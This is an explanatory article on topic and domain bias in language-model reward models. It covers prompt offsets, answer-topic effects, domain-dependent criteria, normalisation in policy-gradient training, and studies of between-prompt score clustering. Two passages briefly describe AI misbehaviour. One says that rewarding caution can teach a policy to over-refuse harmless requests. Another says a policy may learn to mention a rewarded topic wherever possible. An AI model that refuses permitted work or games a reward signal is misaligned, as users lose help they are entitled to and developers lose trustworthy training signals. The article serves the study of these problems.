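# Topic and Domain Bias in Reward Models

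## What a reward model is and how the subject can affect its score

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for how good the answer is. The companies and researchers who build language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, use these scores to train their models, to choose between several answers and to decide which texts to keep as training data. A reward model has topic bias, or domain bias, when its score depends on what the prompt or answer is about in a way that the quality of the answer does not explain. A domain here is a broad subject, such as medicine, law or programming.

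The condition about quality causes most of the difficulty. Language models write better answers on some subjects than on others, and some subjects call for a different kind of answer, so even a perfect reward model would score answers about chemistry and cooking differently.

### From preferences to a score

A prompt is the text that a user gives a language model, such as a question, an instruction, or sometimes a whole conversation up to that point. For many prompts, like a request for a letter of condolence, nobody can write down a rule that scores the answers. But most people can tell which of two letters is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert says one of the core reasons the approach works is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

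Developers therefore collect preference pairs, each consisting of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is preferred. Human labellers often record how strong their preference is, on a scale of perhaps five or eight points, but developers commonly reduce this to a plain choice before training. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) explains that labels can also come from checks against a known right answer or from the verdicts of other language models.

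The label is relative. Lambert points out that the preferred answer only has to be better than the alternative, so both answers can be right or both wrong. Two terrible answers about tax law make as valid a pair as two excellent answers about gardening, and the labels don't show which subject got the better answers.

To make a reward model, developers usually take an existing language model and train it further on many pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, until it tends to give the preferred answer the higher score. The standard method, the Bradley-Terry formula, uses the difference between the two scores. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, describe the result as a function r(x, y) of a prompt x and an answer y. The score depends on the text, regardless of which system wrote it. Developers start from a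 language model because judging an answer requires understanding the prompt, but this also lets the score depend on anything in the text, including its subject.

Early reward models scored one kind of work, such as summaries. General-purpose ones now score conversation, mathematics and code on a single scale, but a 2 for a poem may not mean the same as a 2 for a computer program. Some reward models also write an assessment. The training recipe in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses a generative reward model, a language model that first writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two answers, then gives each a helpfulness score and ranks them.

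### What developers do with the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. The policy writes answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually aim for a high average reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model, to keep the policy from producing strange text that happens to score well. For example, the open recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of conversations. It scores the policy's answers with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an openly available reward model, and subtracts a deduction for length. Its algorithm, GRPO, compares each answer with the others the policy wrote for the same prompt.

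In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to one prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This process does not train the language model.

In filtering, developers score answers to thousands of prompts and keep the best as training data. They can choose the best in two ways, which Lambert illustrates with a table of invented scores for four answers to each of five prompts. Keeping the top answer to each prompt gives one answer per prompt. Keeping the five highest-scoring answers in the whole table gives two from one prompt and none from another, whose best answer scored only 0.6. Only the second rule compares answers to different prompts, so its results depend on whether a score means the same thing from one prompt to the next.

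*Fixing It in Post* (2025), a comparison of public training datasets, considers this second kind of filter. It examines reward scores for answers in one dataset, Tulu, and notes that keeping only those above a threshold of 0 or 1 might leave mostly mathematics and coding. The scores alone cannot show whether the mathematics and coding answers were better or the reward model gives those subjects higher scores whatever the answer.

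### Where the subject enters

Suppose one user asks how to prune a rose bush and another asks how to appeal against a parking fine. Each gets one good answer and one mediocre answer, and careful readers would rate the two good answers equally and the two mediocre answers equally. The reward model scores the rose answers 3.0 and 1.5 and the parking answers 1.0 and −0.5, so each parking answer scores two points lower than the rose answer of the same quality. This is a **prompt offset**, an amount (here negative) added to the scores of all answers to one prompt.

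In this example, best-of-n sampling still picks the good answer on both prompts, because that answer scores highest on each. But a filter that keeps every answer scoring above 1.2 keeps both rose answers, including the mediocre one, and discards the good answer about parking. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) makes the general point that adding any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt leaves every comparison within that prompt unchanged, but can change which answers a developer selects from a pool of many prompts.

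An **answer-topic effect** is a change in score caused by what an answer mentions, with its quality held fixed. Suppose a pupil asks for an example sentence containing the word "although", and one answer is about astronomy and the other about football. Both are correct, clear and equally long, but the reward model gives the astronomy sentence 2.4 and the football sentence 1.6. Here best-of-n sampling makes a small error, because it always picks the astronomy sentence over the equally good football one. Reinforcement learning could make this worse, because a policy that gets more reward for mentioning stars and planets may start to mention them whenever a prompt allows it.

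With a **domain-dependent criterion**, the subject changes what counts as a good answer. For example, one user asks how long to rest a sprained ankle, and another asks how long to rest bread dough. Each prompt has a plain answer, which gives only a length of time, and a cautious answer, which gives the same length of time and suggests asking an expert. For the dough, the plain answer scores 2.0 and the cautious one scores 1.2. For the ankle, the scores are reversed. Both subjects average 1.6, so comparing only the averages would not reveal that the reward model applies opposite standards to the two prompts.

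A toy formula keeps these apart:

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + c(x) + t(y) + w(x) · k(y)

Here q is the part of the score that tracks quality on any subject, c is the prompt offset, t is the amount an answer gains or loses for what it mentions, k is how cautious the answer is, and w is the weight that caution carries on the prompt's subject. When two answers to the same prompt are compared, c cancels, but t and w can both change which answer scores higher. A real reward model's score may not separate cleanly into these terms. For instance, the same word can shift the scores of all answers to a prompt and also change the standard for judging them, and an investigator who sees only final scores has to work out the size of each effect.

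A topic bias depends on what the text is about, unlike length bias and flattery bias, which can arise on any subject. Length bias concerns how long an answer is, and flattery bias concerns how readily it agrees with the user. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) studies both in current reward models.

### Confound or real difference

People read a reward score as a measure of quality. If the score changes with the subject while quality stays the same, the subject is a confound, meaning that it affects a score that should depend only on quality. A difference in scores is legitimate when the answers really differ in quality or when the subject calls for a different kind of answer.

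Average scores do not separate these cases. For example, a reward model with no topic bias might give 2.5 to each right answer and 0 to each wrong one. If a policy answers 80% of history questions and 30% of geometry questions correctly, history averages 2.0 and geometry 0.75, which looks like a bias against geometry. Averages can also hide a real bias. If the policy answers every law question correctly but the reward model takes half a point off every answer about law, law also averages 2.0, the same as history.

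The first situation is ordinary. Hasanaliyev and colleagues assume that a language model will answer some prompts better than others. Similarly, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski note that, when filtering, a developer may want to select partly for how good a prompt's answers are as a group. Erasing every difference in scores between prompts would remove the offsets, but it would also remove any accurate information about which prompts got good answers.

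The natural way to test whether topic affects the score is to change an answer's topic and leave everything else alone. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, describe what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose an investigator tests whether a reward model responds to sentiment by comparing the average scores of positive and negative answers. If the negative answers also contain more typing errors, the comparison can show a large effect even when sentiment has no effect on the score. The investigator needs the average difference in score, R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)), where Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one answer to prompt X that differ only in the attribute being tested. Two such versions are called a counterfactual pair. The astronomy and football sentences come close to being one. Such pairs are much harder to write for longer answers, because changing the subject of an essay changes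 most of its words.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call a feature of an answer spurious if, given the prompt and the answer's other features, the expected true reward does not depend on it. Astronomy is spurious when the prompt asks for any sentence with "although", but not when the prompt asks about Saturn. Reber and colleagues make a similar point in a footnote, that a recipe can help someone with a cooking question but not someone with a history question. A reward model that scored "mentions food" the same on every prompt would therefore be wrong on some of them. The definition does not help with prompt offsets, however, because it holds the prompt fixed, so any property of the prompt alone satisfies it automatically.

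Lamparth and colleagues also warn that spurious features usually carry some information about quality. Longer answers often do contain more, which explains part of the link between length and reward. The same is presumably true of topics. If the answers that mention drug interactions tend to come from more competent writers, a higher average score for those answers is partly justified, and only comparing answers from equally competent writers would reveal the part that isn't.

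Criteria can differ between domains by design. The benchmark that Malik and colleagues built to test reward models has six domains, each with its own definition of the right answer. It is the factually accurate answer in one domain, the answer that obeys an instruction such as avoiding the letter "u" in another, and the answer that complies or declines as the request warrants in the safety domain. OpenAI built subject-specific standards into the reward itself. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, assign each safety-related prompt to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, and each category has a written specification of which answers are safe. The reward is helpfulness times safety, each between 0 and 1. A detailed and very useful answer that seriously breaks the specification therefore scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a polite refusal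 with some safe suggestions might score 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. The detailed answer would easily score higher on a question about bread dough, but OpenAI wants the refusal to score higher in biology and cybersecurity, where the same information can help a student or an attacker.

The ankle and dough questions differ in how much harm a wrong answer could do. A question about how to kill a frozen computer program, by contrast, only sounds dangerous because it shares a verb with a question about murder. Rewarding caution on prompts like this is a mistake because it can teach a policy over-refusal, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones.

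How to hold quality fixed thus depends on the effect being measured. The simplest case is length. Fein and colleagues make a correct answer to a school mathematics problem wordier while keeping it correct, and ask only that the extra length not change the reward. An investigator can test the topic of an answer in much the same way, by swapping one subject for another in a text that works equally well with either. Prompt offsets are harder to test, because a question about roses and a question about parking fines have no answer in common. The investigator needs some outside measure of quality, such as human ratings on a shared scale, and has to trust that a 4 means the same for a sonnet as for a tax form. For a domain-dependent criterion, even with perfect ratings, somebody would still have to decide how much caution a question about a sprained ankle calls for.

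## What pairwise training leaves undetermined

A reward model trained on preference pairs learns how far apart the scores of two answers to the same prompt should be. The pairs contain no information about how high both scores should be, so pairwise training cannot correct an offset shared by all answers to a prompt.

### The Bradley-Terry loss

The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If y₁ and y₂ are answers to prompt x, the predicted chance that a labeller prefers y₁ is

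P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible. For a pair in which the labeller preferred y₊ to y₋, the loss, which is the penalty that training tries to reduce, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

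Now add any amount c(x) that depends only on the prompt:

[r(x, y₊) + c(x)] − [r(x, y₋) + c(x)] = r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋),

so −log σ of the left side equals −log σ of the right side.

Two reward models that differ only by a function of the prompt fit every preference pair equally well. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, treat such rewards as equivalent and describe this as a well-known gap in what preference data can determine. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, concludes that a reward model's zero level is arbitrary for each prompt.

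An offset that the labels leave free need not be random. Hasanaliyev and colleagues point out that a language model's average score on a prompt depends on this offset, so the score isn't guaranteed to be predictable from the prompt, but in practice they could predict much of it. They guess that this may be because preference datasets contain many prompts with only a few answers each, which could push the network towards a single scale that works for all of them. Their other guess is that some answers, such as refusals, may get low scores in training whatever the prompt, which would tie the scales of different prompts together. In either case, the offsets would come from how the network generalises, and they could easily vary with the subject of the prompt.

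### Data that would settle the offset

Absolute ratings do determine the offset. Suppose raters give two answers about medication 4 and 3, and the reward model scores them 2 and 1. The gap between the scores is right, and adding 2 to both would not change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on that gap. But it would reduce a regression loss, the average squared distance between scores and ratings, from 4 to zero. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the regression loss into an error within the prompt and the squared distance between the prompt's mean score and its mean rating. Pairwise training has no equivalent of the second part.

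They tested how much this matters by training small reward models on the same 6,667 pairs from HelpSteer2, a public dataset of rated answers. Some models learned from the ratings and others from the preferences, using the Bradley-Terry loss. When each model picked the best of four answers to every test prompt, the average human ratings of the two groups' picks differed by only 0.016 points on a scale from 0 to 4. When each model instead kept the top 30% of answers across all the prompts, the rating-trained models' selections were rated 0.18 points higher on average.

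Regression differs from the Bradley-Terry loss in other ways, so the more informative experiment changed only the second part of the regression loss. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained some models with each prompt's correct mean rating, some with the means shuffled among prompts, and some with no mean. Among the larger models, those trained without a mean ordered answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately than those trained with correct means (76.1% against 75.3%), but the 30% of answers they kept were rated 0.118 points lower. Models trained with shuffled means did about as badly, so the benefit came from having the right mean for each prompt.

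With ratings, however, the offset depends on the raters' habits. If the people who rate medical answers are stricter than the people who rate recipes, a reward model trained by regression on those ratings will learn to score medical answers lower.

Comparisons across prompts can also fix the offset. A labeller might read a cooking question with its answer beside a medication question with its answer, and judge which answer does its job better. The difference in scores is then

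r(x₁, y₁) + c(x₁) − r(x₂, y₂) − c(x₂),

and the offsets no longer cancel. If the labeller prefers a medication answer scoring 2 to a cooking answer scoring 3, the reward model had given that result a probability of only 27%. Raising all medication scores by two points would lift it to 73%, so training now has a reason to raise them. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, show that nothing in the Bradley-Terry formula requires both answers to share a prompt. Under certain smoothness assumptions, they prove that with enough comparisons the learned scores approach the true reward up to one additive constant. A single constant shared by every score does no harm, since it cannot favour one subject over another.

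Their own argument for mixing prompts is mainly about labelling errors. Labellers make more mistakes when two answers are close in quality, as two answers from one language model to the same prompt often are. In their simulations, reward models trained on 40,000 pairs of answers to different prompts chose better answers than models trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the same-prompt answers were similar in quality and shrank when one was clearly better.

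These simulations are weak evidence about topic offsets. Sun and colleagues evaluated the reward models with best-of-n sampling, which compares answers to the same prompt and so cannot test whether the offsets are right. They also used another reward model in place of human labellers. If its developers had trained it on same-prompt pairs, its labels for pairs that span prompts would reflect its own arbitrary offsets.

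### Two subjects in one pool

A reward model might score two answers to a cooking question 4 and 3, and two answers to a medication question 2 and 1. A developer could use the raw scores, subtract each prompt's mean (3.5 for cooking and 1.5 for medication), or subtract the batch mean of 2.5.

| Answer | Raw score | Minus prompt mean | Minus batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cooking answer | 4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
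| Weaker cooking answer | 3 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Better medication answer | 2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Weaker medication answer | 1 | −0.5 | −1.5 |

A filter that keeps the top half by raw score keeps both cooking answers and neither medication answer. Subtracting each prompt's mean score leaves one answer at +0.5 and one at −0.5 for each question, so the top half then contains the better answer to each. Subtracting the batch mean shifts all four scores by the same amount, so the filter still keeps only the cooking answers.

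The right selection depends on whether the two-point difference is an offset or a real difference in quality. If the difference in quality is real, subtracting each prompt's mean score replaces a good cooking answer with a worse one about medication.

### Why reinforcement learning mostly tolerates an offset

A policy-gradient algorithm changes the policy's parameters in the direction that makes a sampled answer more likely, in proportion to its reward. If π(y | x) is the probability that the policy writes y, that direction is the gradient ∇ log π(y | x). The offset's average contribution to the update is

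Σ π(y | x) · c(x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = c(x) · ∇ Σ π(y | x) = c(x) · ∇ 1 = 0,

where the sums run over all possible answers. The probabilities always add up to one, so a bonus that goes to every answer cannot make them all more likely.

In the medication example, suppose the policy writes each answer half the time and one parameter controls the balance, with higher values favouring the better answer. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.5 for the better answer and −0.5 for the weaker one. With raw scores, the update is 2 × 0.5 = +1 when the policy writes the better answer and 1 × (−0.5) = −0.5 when it writes the weaker one, an average of +0.25. Subtracting the batch mean of 2.5 changes the two updates to −0.25 and +0.75, but the average is still +0.25. The negative update makes the better answer less likely when the policy writes it, which looks like a penalty for discussing medication.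 But writing the weaker answer produces a larger update in the opposite direction, so the policy still improves over many samples.

Subtracting the prompt mean makes both updates exactly +0.25, which removes the noise without changing the average. Raw cooking scores are even noisier, with updates of +2 and −1.5 around the same average. A subject whose scores lie far from the number being subtracted therefore gives the policy a less reliable signal, and the policy may learn less about that subject in a short training run. Rafailov and colleagues warn that without a prompt-level correction, policy gradients can vary so much that learning becomes unstable.

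An algorithm's baseline is the number it subtracts from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GRPO's baseline as local to the prompt, because it comes from the group of answers sampled for that prompt. Lambert describes a closely related algorithm, RLOO, in which the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the other answers in the group.

The offset c(x) also does not change the policy that training would ideally reach. When developers maximise reward minus β times a penalty for departing from a starting model, the best policy multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(r(x, y)/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. Adding c(x) to the reward multiplies the result for every answer to prompt x by the same factor, e^(c(x)/β), which the rescaling cancels.

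The proof of this cancellation assumes on-policy training, in which the current policy writes the answers, but Lambert notes that most algorithms in practice learn from answers by a slightly older version. PPO, a widely used algorithm, also trains a second network, the value function, to predict rewards and serve as the baseline. *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* (2023) proves that adding an offset can change PPO's updates even when the answers are identical, because the value function has to learn the offset too. The same theorem shows that an offset does not change the updates in Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

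Applying a nonlinear function to the scores before subtracting the mean also prevents the offset from canceling, as *RLBFF* (2025) acknowledges for its own reward. If a developer uses the sigmoid function σ to squeeze scores into the range from 0 to 1, the cooking scores of 4 and 3 become 0.98 and 0.95, while the medication scores of 2 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.73. Both gaps were one point before, but the medication gap is now about five times the cooking gap, so training rewards the better answer more strongly for medication than for cooking.

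### Where an offset changes the result

The table below extends a list by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski to cover reinforcement learning.

| Use of the scores | Effect of a prompt offset |
|---|---|
| Ranking answers to one prompt | None |
| Best-of-n sampling | None |
| Comparing language models on the same prompts | Cancels |
| Policy gradient, group mean subtracted | Cancels |
| Policy gradient, batch mean or nothing subtracted | Adds noise but no average push |
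| PPO with a value function | Can change updates while the value function learns the offset |
| Keeping the top fraction of a pool | Changes which answers stay |
| Accepting answers above a fixed threshold | Changes how many answers pass and how good they are |
| Comparing language models on different prompts | Can change the ranking |

Fixed thresholds are unreliable because a developer usually sets them on one collection of prompts and applies them to another. A system that keeps sampling until an answer scores above 2.5 would accept either cooking answer at once and reject both medication answers. In a test of six released reward models, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski set a threshold for each model that kept 30% of the answers in one half of HelpSteer, an earlier dataset of the same kind as HelpSteer2. The thresholds kept 26% to 35% of the answers in the other half, but for five of the six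 models they kept 46% to 60% of the answers in HelpSteer2. Offsets are one possible cause, but the answers in the two datasets also come from different sources and may differ in quality.

Comparisons of language models go wrong in a similar way. If one model answers only the cooking question and another only the medication question, their averages are 3.5 and 1.5 even if they are equally capable. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski assigned five language models to four mixes of prompts in twenty random ways. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the twenty assignments, depending on the reward model. Subtracting each prompt's mean score did not clearly bring the rankings closer to those of a separate judge, so offsets may not have been the main problem there.

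### When subjects differ in spread

Many algorithms also divide by a standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread around their mean. This addresses a different problem, because two subjects with the same average score can have different score gaps between good and bad answers.

Standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes this as weighting each prompt by one over its standard deviation, whereas RLOO weights all prompts equally. In the extreme case of a group of two answers, only the sign of the reward difference remains, as *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes. Cooking answers scoring 4 and 3 become +1 and −1, and so do medication answers scoring 2.1 and 2.0.

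Whether this is a correction or a distortion depends on why the medication scores are close. The reward model might use a narrow range for medication even when the answers differ greatly in quality, in which case dividing restores a real difference. But the answers could be almost equally good, and dividing would then make a trivial difference affect training as much as a real one. Preference labels carry some information about scale, though none about the offset. Stretching a one-point gap to two points raises the predicted preference from 73% to 88%, so a narrow range may mean that labellers often disagreed about medication.

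Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch preserves the relative sizes of the score differences. After subtracting group means, the cooking answers are at ±0.5 and the medication answers at ±0.05, so dividing both by the same number leaves cooking with ten times the influence. However, an offset between subjects can still affect training if the algorithm computes the standard deviation from raw scores. For example, scores of 4 and 3 in one subject and 2 and 1 in the other have a standard deviation of 1.12, compared with 0.5 without the two-point offset. The offset therefore more than halves every update, which slows learning in both subjects without favouring either.

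Experiments disagree about how much the choice matters:

- *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used graded rewards and found that training improved faster without division by the group's standard deviation. Its example is that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 come out looking like rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55.
- *Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for reasoning models, found the group mean combined with the batch standard deviation more robust.
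- *Magistral* (2025), a report on training a reasoning model, compared group division, division within a small batch, and no division, and found no significant difference.

The type of reward may explain part of the disagreement. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) calculates that with right-or-wrong rewards and at most 16 answers per group, any group with mixed results has a standard deviation of at least 0.24. The largest possible value is 0.5, so dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weight of two such groups by a factor of about two at most. A reward model's scores have no such minimum, and the standard deviation can be close to zero for two nearly identical answers. Results from mathematics problems with right-or-wrong rewards may therefore understate the effect on a mixture of subjects scored by a reward model.

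### Why an answer-topic effect survives

All of these methods subtract or divide by a number that is the same for every answer to a prompt. An answer-topic effect differs among those answers, so none of the methods removes it. In the earlier example of a sentence containing "although", the astronomy answer scored 2.4 and the equally good football answer scored 1.6. Subtracting the prompt mean gives +0.4 and −0.4, and subtracting any batch mean leaves the same gap of 0.8. Then dividing by the group's standard deviation widens the gap, giving +1 and −1, the same values a group of two would get if one answer were excellent and the other useless.

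The effect also changes the average policy gradient. If the policy writes each sentence half the time, the average update is 0.5 × 2.4 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.5 = +0.2 towards astronomy, and more samples only make that push more reliable. If the starting model gives the two sentences even odds, the formula for the best policy gives odds of e^(0.8/β) to 1 in favour of astronomy. Those odds are about 2 to 1 when β is 1 but nearly 3,000 to 1 when β is 0.1, and Rafailov and colleagues tried both values in their experiments. A small bonus for a topic can therefore make the policy choose it almost every time when the penalty for departing from the starting model is weak.

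Subtracting the mean reward for each prompt does not remove a criterion that varies by domain, because it leaves the ranking of answers to the same prompt unchanged. If a reward model prefers the cautious answer to a question about a sprained ankle but not to one about bread dough, it will still do so after the subtraction.

Unlike an offset, an answer-topic effect can be corrected by preference labels during training, but only if the dataset contains pairs whose answers are about different subjects. If labellers are indifferent between astronomy and football, pairs with one answer on each will push the two scores together. When both answers in every pair are about the same subject, the topic bonus cancels just as an offset does, and it affects the ranking only later, when a policy writes answers on different subjects to the same prompt.

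## How much released reward models' scores vary from prompt to prompt

Pairwise training doesn't fix the offset each prompt adds to its answers' scores, so a reward model could score all prompts on one scale or give them widely different offsets. In released models, answers to the same prompt tend to get similar scores. In one dataset this is true even though human ratings of the same answers show no such tendency. It is harder to establish whether offsets or real differences in quality cause this.

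### Computing the between-prompt share

The **between-prompt share** is the fraction of the variation in scores that lies between prompts and not among answers to one prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimate it as an intraclass correlation, a standard statistic for how alike the members of a group are. It treats each score as the sum of a prompt part, which all answers to the prompt have in common, and an answer part. If σ²ₐ is the variance of the prompt part and σ²ₑ the variance of the answer part, then

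share = σ²ₐ / (σ²ₐ + σ²ₑ).

If the share is 0, two answers to the same prompt have scores no more alike than two answers to different prompts. If it is 1, every answer to a prompt gets the same score.

The variance of the prompt averages tends to overestimate σ²ₐ, because averages also differ by chance. If a reward model scored answers at random and each prompt had two answers, the variance of the averages would still be about half the variance of the scores. The usual estimate subtracts the variance due to chance. For example, suppose two answers about cooking score 4 and 3, and two about medication score 2 and 1. The averages are 3.5 and 1.5, and their variance is 2. The variance among answers to the same prompt is 0.5, and half of that, 0.25, is subtracted from 2 to give an estimate of 1.75 for σ²ₐ. The prompt's share of the total variance is therefore 1.75 / (1.75 + 0.5) = 0.78. When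 the true share is close to zero, the subtraction can produce a slightly negative estimate.

The share is a ratio, so a reward model can have a high share because its offsets are large or because it barely distinguishes answers to the same prompt. The share also changes if a developer applies an increasing function to all the scores, even though a filter would still keep the same answers. For these reasons, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski do not use the share to decide which reward model is better.

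### Reward scores cluster more than human ratings

The main comparison in Poolwise covers six released reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, three trained on preference pairs and three on ratings. The HelpSteer2 test used 519 prompts with two rated answers each, and the HelpSteer test used 378 prompts with four each.

| Scores from | Training data | Share on HelpSteer2 | Share on HelpSteer |
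|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Pairs | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Pairs | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Pairs | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Human helpfulness ratings | – | −0.01 | 0.26 |

On HelpSteer, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski extended the comparison to eighteen scorers, including reward models with up to 72 billion parameters and three ordinary language models prompted to rate answers. All eighteen had shares between 0.45 and 0.65. Two of Anthropic's commercial models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, had shares of 0.46 to 0.60 across the two datasets. The clustering therefore also occurs in large models and in scorers that weren't trained on pairwise comparisons.

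Random error in human ratings makes answers to the same prompt look less alike, which lowers the human share. Only one person rated each HelpSteer answer, and correcting for rating error under four assumptions about reliability gives human shares of 0.32 to 0.55. The upper end of that range overlaps with the reward models' shares, so rating error could explain much of the gap on HelpSteer.

Noise cannot explain the gap on HelpSteer2, because correcting a share of about zero for noise still gives about zero. HelpSteer2's raters scored the answers to a prompt in sequence, and they may have used the scale partly to contrast them. In the training data, the ratings of two answers to the same prompt had a slight negative correlation (−0.08). The raters did record differences between prompts when they rated how complex an answer was, and those ratings had a share of 0.63. The two datasets also differ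 in who wrote the answers and who rated them, and Modrzejewski and Radzikowski could not separate these causes.

### Prompts, answers and the fit between them

An offset is only one possible source of clustering. Answers to the same prompt also resemble one another in vocabulary, format and length, any of which may affect a reward model's score.

To remove the influence of the original prompts, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond.", and scored the answers again. An offset that depends only on the prompt is then the same for every answer and cannot cause clustering. The six models' shares on HelpSteer2 were still between 0.44 and 0.59, and URM's rose from 0.34 to 0.59.

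This doesn't establish that the answers caused the original clustering, because the averages also changed. On HelpSteer2, the correlation between a prompt's average score before and after the replacement was 0.81 for Tulu-3, so largely the same prompts stayed high, but it was only 0.14 for URM and 0.13 for the Llama-based Skywork model. On HelpSteer, the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.54. For several models, then, the fixed instruction replaced one pattern of clustering with another. For instance, an essay may be a reasonable reply to "Please respond.", while a single number that correctly answers an arithmetic question looks like a mistake. The instruction also makes the inputs unlike those the reward model normally scores.

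In a different test, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski scored the same polite, empty reply after every HelpSteer2 prompt. If offsets explained most of the variation, prompts whose real answers score high on average should also give this reply a high score. The correlation between the two ranged from −0.30 for DPA to 0.40 for Tulu-3, which is weak support at best. However, an empty reply is a worse failure on some prompts than on others, so its score doesn't isolate the offset either.

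They also scored each answer after four prompts drawn at random from the rest of the dataset, a swap that some researchers build into training. These wrong prompts lowered scores by an average of 1.1 standard deviations for Tulu-3 and 3.2 to 3.7 for the other five models. Between 88% and 99% of answers scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four wrong ones. The results changed little when the wrong prompts were similar to the original in wording or meaning. When another language model wrote a related prompt that asked for something else, scores fell by 1.1 to 2.6 standard deviations. Rewording the original prompt moved scores by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations.

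These results show that reward models take the prompt into account when scoring an answer. They are weaker evidence about offsets, because moving an answer from prompt x to prompt x′ changes its score by c(x′) − c(x) as well as by the penalty for a poor fit, and the offsets largely average out over many random swaps. However, one finding does suggest that offsets differ between prompts. In mismatched pairs, replacing the wrong prompt with another wrong one changed the score about as much as replacing the answer.

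Some of the clustering is related to the prompt's format and length. For all six models, the HelpSteer2 share was lower among prompts with a single user message (0.28 to 0.45) than in the full set, which includes longer conversations. Among the single-message prompts, answers to the longer half of the prompts scored lower than answers to the shorter half for all seventeen scorers tested, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings differed by 0.05, and the 95% interval included zero. For ten of the seventeen scorers, the gap was clearly larger than the human gap.

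The lower scores for long prompts look more like a bias than most of the other results, since people saw no clear drop in quality. But substantial gaps remained when a fixed instruction replaced the prompts, so prompt length cannot be the whole cause. Something in the answers to long prompts, whether written by people or models, also lowers the score.

### Evidence that prompt averages track quality

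On HelpSteer, the differences between prompts are related to how good the answers are, so they are not purely arbitrary. Across prompts, each model's average score correlated with the average human rating at 0.40 to 0.58. Part of this could come from judging the same answers, so Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also took the model's average from half of each prompt's answers and the human average from the other half. The correlation was then 0.22 to 0.31. Human averages from the two halves correlated at only 0.38, so the models come fairly close to predicting human ratings as well as other human ratings do.

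The relation falls to nearly zero (−0.03 to 0.15) when the fixed instruction replaces the prompt. Any information the averages give about quality therefore depends on scoring the answer together with its question.

The most practical test is **reference centering**, which subtracts from each score the mean score of separately generated answers to the same prompt. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski generated twelve such answers per HelpSteer prompt with two small language models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, then compared the top 30% of answers by raw score with the top 30% by centered score. If prompt averages were mostly arbitrary, subtracting them should improve the selection.

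Centering made the selection worse for all six models. The answers kept by raw score had average helpfulness ratings of 3.20 to 3.33 on the scale from 0 to 4, compared with 2.83 for a random selection and 3.73 for the best possible one. Centering lowered the average by 0.07 points for DPA and by 0.33 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, with the other four in between. The loss appeared at every cutoff from 10% to 70%.

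Centering changes only how many answers the filter takes from each prompt, and it replaced 23% to 50% of the selected answers. The removed answers averaged 3.15 to 3.31, and their replacements averaged 2.65 to 2.92.

Subtracting only a fraction of the reference mean did not help. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tried fractions from 0 to 1, chose the best on half of the prompts, and found that it was zero for nearly every model. More complex formulas that combined the raw score with the reference mean also gave no clear improvement on held-out prompts.

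The same pattern mostly held on other tasks with other measures of quality:

- On IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey instructions, centering lowered the pass rate of the selected answers by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six models.
- On RoSE, a set of news summaries with a score for how many of the important facts each covers, the selection got worse for five of the six models, though the loss was clearly distinguishable from zero for only four. The exception, ArmoRM, barely changed.
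- With the two Claude models as scorers, centering lowered helpfulness on HelpSteer by 0.10 and 0.22 points.

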